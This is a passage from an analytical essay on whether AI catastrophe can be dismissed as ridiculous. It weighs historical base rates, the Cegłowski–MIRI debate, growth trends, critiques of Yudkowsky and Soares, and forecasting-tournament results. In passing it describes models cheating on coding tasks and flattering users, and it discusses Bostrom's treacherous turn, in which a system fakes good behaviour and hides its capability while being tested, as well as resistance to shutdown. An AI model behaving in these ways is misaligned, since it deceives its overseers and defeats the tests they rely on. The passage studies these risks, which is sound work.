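The starting figure is low partly because so many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. One commenter on *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* says his friends make this point whenever AI risk comes up. Another commenter, objecting to a different argument in the essay, points out that no civilization can look back on a series of its own apocalypses. The same point might seem to make the record of failed prophecies worthless, since nobody would be left to count a correct prediction of human extinction.

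The record of failed doomsday predictions still has some value. People can often check the reasons for a failed prophecy as well as the outcome. If no UFO was ever coming, for example, the prophets had no useful method, and the world didn't survive by luck. Predictions of lesser disasters, such as famines and economic collapses, also leave plenty of survivors to record whether they came true. But even setting survivorship aside, a hundred comparable predictions that all failed would only rule out a success rate above about 3%, with 95% confidence, and few people would ignore a 3% chance of human extinction.

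Cegłowski's talk opens in 1945, when physicists were preparing to test the first atomic bomb and somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. The physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Someone who dismissed the idea as absurd would also have been right, but the physicists had a far better reason for going ahead. Cegłowski argues that they could rely on their calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood, whereas nobody understands minds nearly as well. That is a reason to distrust confident arguments both for and against an AI catastrophe.

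### When arguments outweigh appearances

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, replied in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The response accepts that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong, and that a cranky appearance is evidence against an idea. But it holds that appearance no longer counts against an idea once there are good arguments for it. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost.

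MIRI argues more generally that remarks about a person's appearance work equally well against true and false claims. You can insult a clown whether he says that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, but you can show that his claim implies 0 = 1 only in the second case. MIRI also imagines the plant breeder Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone who makes such a prediction is right, so a listener relying on the outside view would have dismissed him too.

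That listener would still have been right about nearly everyone. Missing the one Borlaug matters mainly if he needs the listener's help, since otherwise he carries on breeding wheat anyway. The more harm a mistake would do, the less a small probability justifies refusing to examine the evidence.

Examining an argument helps only people who can tell whether it is good. Suppose an engineer finds 90% of true claims in her field convincing, and only 1% of false ones. Her being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 90, and would raise a 1% probability to about 48%. The persuadable listener, hearing the same argument and feeling just as sure, should stop at 1.5%. He still has to count the robes as evidence, because he can't tell whether the argument is good.

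He could ask what people who can check the argument think of it. MIRI prefers examining the arguments themselves, but adds that the concern looks respectable even to someone judging by appearances, and names researchers such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. But people who study a danger for years are often those who were worried to begin with. Carlsmith says this is true of his own friends and colleagues, and he expects it to distort his thinking in ways he can't easily correct. He also admits to a background sense that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but only hazily.

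Cegłowski also offered inside-view arguments, several of which question whether intelligence brings power. He argues that Einstein couldn't have reasoned an unwilling cat into a carrier, and notes that when Australian troops with machine guns tried to wipe out emus in the 1930s, the emus won by scattering. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, since people who once fought rats with clubs now have traps, poison and birth control. It adds that a program with an internet connection could hire somebody to catch the cat. Both sides are reasoning from familiar animals, and it is hard to decide whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the emus or the rats.

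### A 12,000-year trend

*Formalizing* also contains an outside-view argument that doesn't depend on who is speaking. If we knew nothing about history, we would expect the distant future to contain no people, because most possible arrangements of matter contain none. But for about 12,000 years the total value of what people consume has tended to rise, through wars, plagues and the fall of empires. This is strong evidence that the future will contain plenty of things that people like. A clever theory may predict that the trend will break, but such theories often fail, and when one does, the sceptic can go back to expecting the trend to continue.

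The argument has a serious flaw, acknowledged in a footnote to the essay. The trend is a straight line only on a graph whose horizontal axis measures the time remaining until 2047, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Suppose, for simplicity, that output doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It doubles between 1847 and 1947, again by 1997 and again by 2022, and it would have to double infinitely many times before 2047, which no economy can do. One commenter concludes that anyone who trusts the line should expect something completely unprecedented within a few decades. The essay's answer is that most people have no equation in mind, only the idea that civilization keeps getting bigger.

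Even that simpler idea depends on what the graph measures. Another commenter points out that it shows the growth of things made on purpose, and that machines could continue that growth after everyone had died. Others propose extrapolating instead from the facts that most civilizations have collapsed, almost every species has gone extinct, and *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of its genus.

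The essay replies that these records would still leave humanity at least a thousand years, or perhaps a million. If the risk is constant, an average of a thousand more years means about a 10% chance of extinction per century, higher than Carlsmith's original estimate for AI, while an average of a million years means about a 0.01% chance. An outside view can therefore support either alarm or indifference, depending on which record one chooses.

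The author called the case for "it is ridiculous" extremely strong, but he didn't dismiss the risk. He guessed that Yudkowsky's model of AI progress would imply about a 99% probability of catastrophe, then reduced this to about 60% to allow for how often good theories fail.

### Theories that fit any evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the theory, set out in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that current training methods produce systems with alien motives. They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in whether the theory is true. They complain that the book relies on parables and contains no predictions that anyone could test on existing systems. They say that when language models turned out to be fairly easy to make friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their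 theory had always allowed for it.

The book's online supplement does list some evidence, including models that cheated on coding tasks, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human faults, so a theory of human-like motives explains these cases better. That is a fair point about these examples, but their theory does not easily explain others, such as the model that learned a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

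A theory that fits every possible observation equally well gains no support from any of them, because the likelihood ratio is always 1. It could still be true, but it becomes less likely relative to a rival whose risky prediction comes true. Suppose chatbots had a 50% chance of seeming friendly under the alien-motives theory and a 95% chance under a rival. Seeing friendly chatbots should then roughly halve the odds of the alien-motives theory against that rival. Millions more friendly chats add little evidence, because under both theories a chatbot that was friendly yesterday is likely to be friendly today.

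Barnett and colleagues also compare a friendly AI system to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everybody, but nobody would believe that without specific evidence. The comparison assumes what is in dispute. We dismiss the poisoning plot because millions of coworkers, with minds like ours, have shared food without killing anyone, and very capable artificial agents have no such record.

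Some readers of the essay objected that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical, and concern behaviour that would appear only in very capable systems. If so, the lack of such behaviour in weaker systems is little evidence that more capable ones won't show it. But people who argue this way ought to say how capable a system must be before the behaviour should appear, or their theory can't be tested. Another reader objected that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so showing that AI systems have human-like motives doesn't show that they are safe.

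The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on weak systems will have to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Developers would find and fix faults during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Both accounts allow for incidents like the unauthorized actions developers reported in 2026, so a better test is whether developers' fixes still work in later, more capable models.

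### When good behaviour stops being evidence

Finding faults in advance works only if they show up in tests. Bostrom warned that they might not, because a system clever enough to know it was being tested could behave well until people could no longer stop it. He called this the *treacherous turn*. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares it to an argument from the philosophy of religion.

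Many philosophers have argued that seemingly pointless suffering is evidence against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. One example is a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. They argue that because the deer's suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, it probably isn't. *Sceptical theists* reject this inference because they think humans know too little to judge what reasons God might have for allowing the suffering.

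Critics reply that sceptical theists must extend their doubt to other judgments. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all she knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, so she seems to have lost her reason to help. One critic adds that she has also lost every argument for God's existence, since they all depend on some claim about what God would do.

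Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create similar problems, though only for beliefs about AI. In one version of Bostrom's warning, the system also pretends to be less capable than it is. If we take that seriously, Danaher writes, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be superintelligent and waiting for its chance. We also couldn't be sure that an AI system's benefits were real, because they might be part of a longer plan.

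He draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. The first is that this degree of suspicion is absurd, because people successfully rely on the past behaviour of all their technology, and refusing to do so resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The second is that the suspicion is justified, in which case Bostrom wasn't worried enough and people should stop developing AI altogether.

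An intermediate position is possible because a test can lose only some of its value. Suppose 99% of safe systems pass a test. An unsafe system passes 10% of the time if it can't fake good behaviour, and 99% of the time if it can. If 5% of unsafe systems can fake it, a pass favours safety by a likelihood ratio of about 7. The ratio falls to 1.8 if half of them can, and to 1 if all of them can. Watson's good behaviour was excellent evidence because its engineers had no reason to think it could represent them or their tests. The same behaviour from a system that can recognise a test deserves much less weight.

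The comparison with theism raises another problem for anyone who says that a superintelligence's motives are beyond human understanding. They can't be confident that it would gather resources or resist being switched off, since those are also claims about what it would do. A sceptic who agrees with them can't call any of its supposed goals absurd either. Arguments like Omohundro's avoid this problem only by claiming to understand one thing about the agent, that it chooses effective means to its goal.

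### Whether any future sounds normal

People who dismiss a catastrophe as too extreme usually have a calmer future in mind. Karnofsky has argued that every view of humanity's long-run future is wild, including the ones that sound cautious. If people or their machines start spreading through the galaxy this century, people alive now are living at an extraordinary moment. If they start in 100,000 years, people alive now are still living almost at the very beginning, because the delay is about a thousandth of one per cent of the galaxy's age. If they never start, something must prevent it for as long as there is anyone to try, and being sure of that is also a bold position.

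He has also pointed out that ordinary economic growth can't continue for long by historical standards. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years becomes about 10<sup>70</sup> times larger, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must eventually slow down, stop or collapse, even though most people alive today think of steady growth as normal.

This weakens the idea that a claim about the future must be false because it describes something extreme. It gives less support to Carlsmith's premises, which concern the next few decades. A sceptic can agree that the next 10,000 years will be bizarre and still expect 2070 to look fairly familiar. MIRI accepts that people should begin by doubting that they live at a turning point, but adds that some people did live through earlier ones, such as the beginnings of farming and industry.

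### What forecasters expected

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence about whether people who find AI catastrophe very improbable are better judges of the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and the others superforecasters (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2%.

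The institute had hoped participants would persuade one another, but they mostly didn't. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's article, said his group hardly argued and that people put much less effort into their estimates than readers assumed.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes a more intensive follow-up in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The median worried participant's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because AI risk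 had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

These sceptics had reasons for doubting that AI would cause a catastrophe. They gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. But they thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. Neither starting point is specifically about AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI changed so little.

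The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Some sceptics also objected to the idea that giving a low probability meant they weren't concerned, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Both groups also named events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the most informative was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that a system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it did not. The worried participants' view was therefore open to evidence, whatever one thinks of the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's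 book. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

By 2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

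| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

So the group that gave the lower estimates of AI risk had also underestimated AI progress more. But the four results are closely related, since the surprisingly fast improvement of language models accounts for much of each one. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple assumption that nothing would change. That assumption did well partly because many questions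 were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which also favors people who expect slow change.

The institute also found almost no correlation between individuals' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. But those questions covered every subject, including climate technology and weapons, so the result doesn't show whether the people who underestimated AI were also the ones who dismissed the danger. That link has been shown only between groups, and superforecasters differ from experts in many other ways, including how they came to take part.

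In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Yet in its survey that spring, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had also expected very capable AI this century and still thought an existential catastrophe by 2100 very unlikely. People can therefore expect rapid progress and still think the risk is low, and sceptics who were wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that a catastrophe is unlikely.
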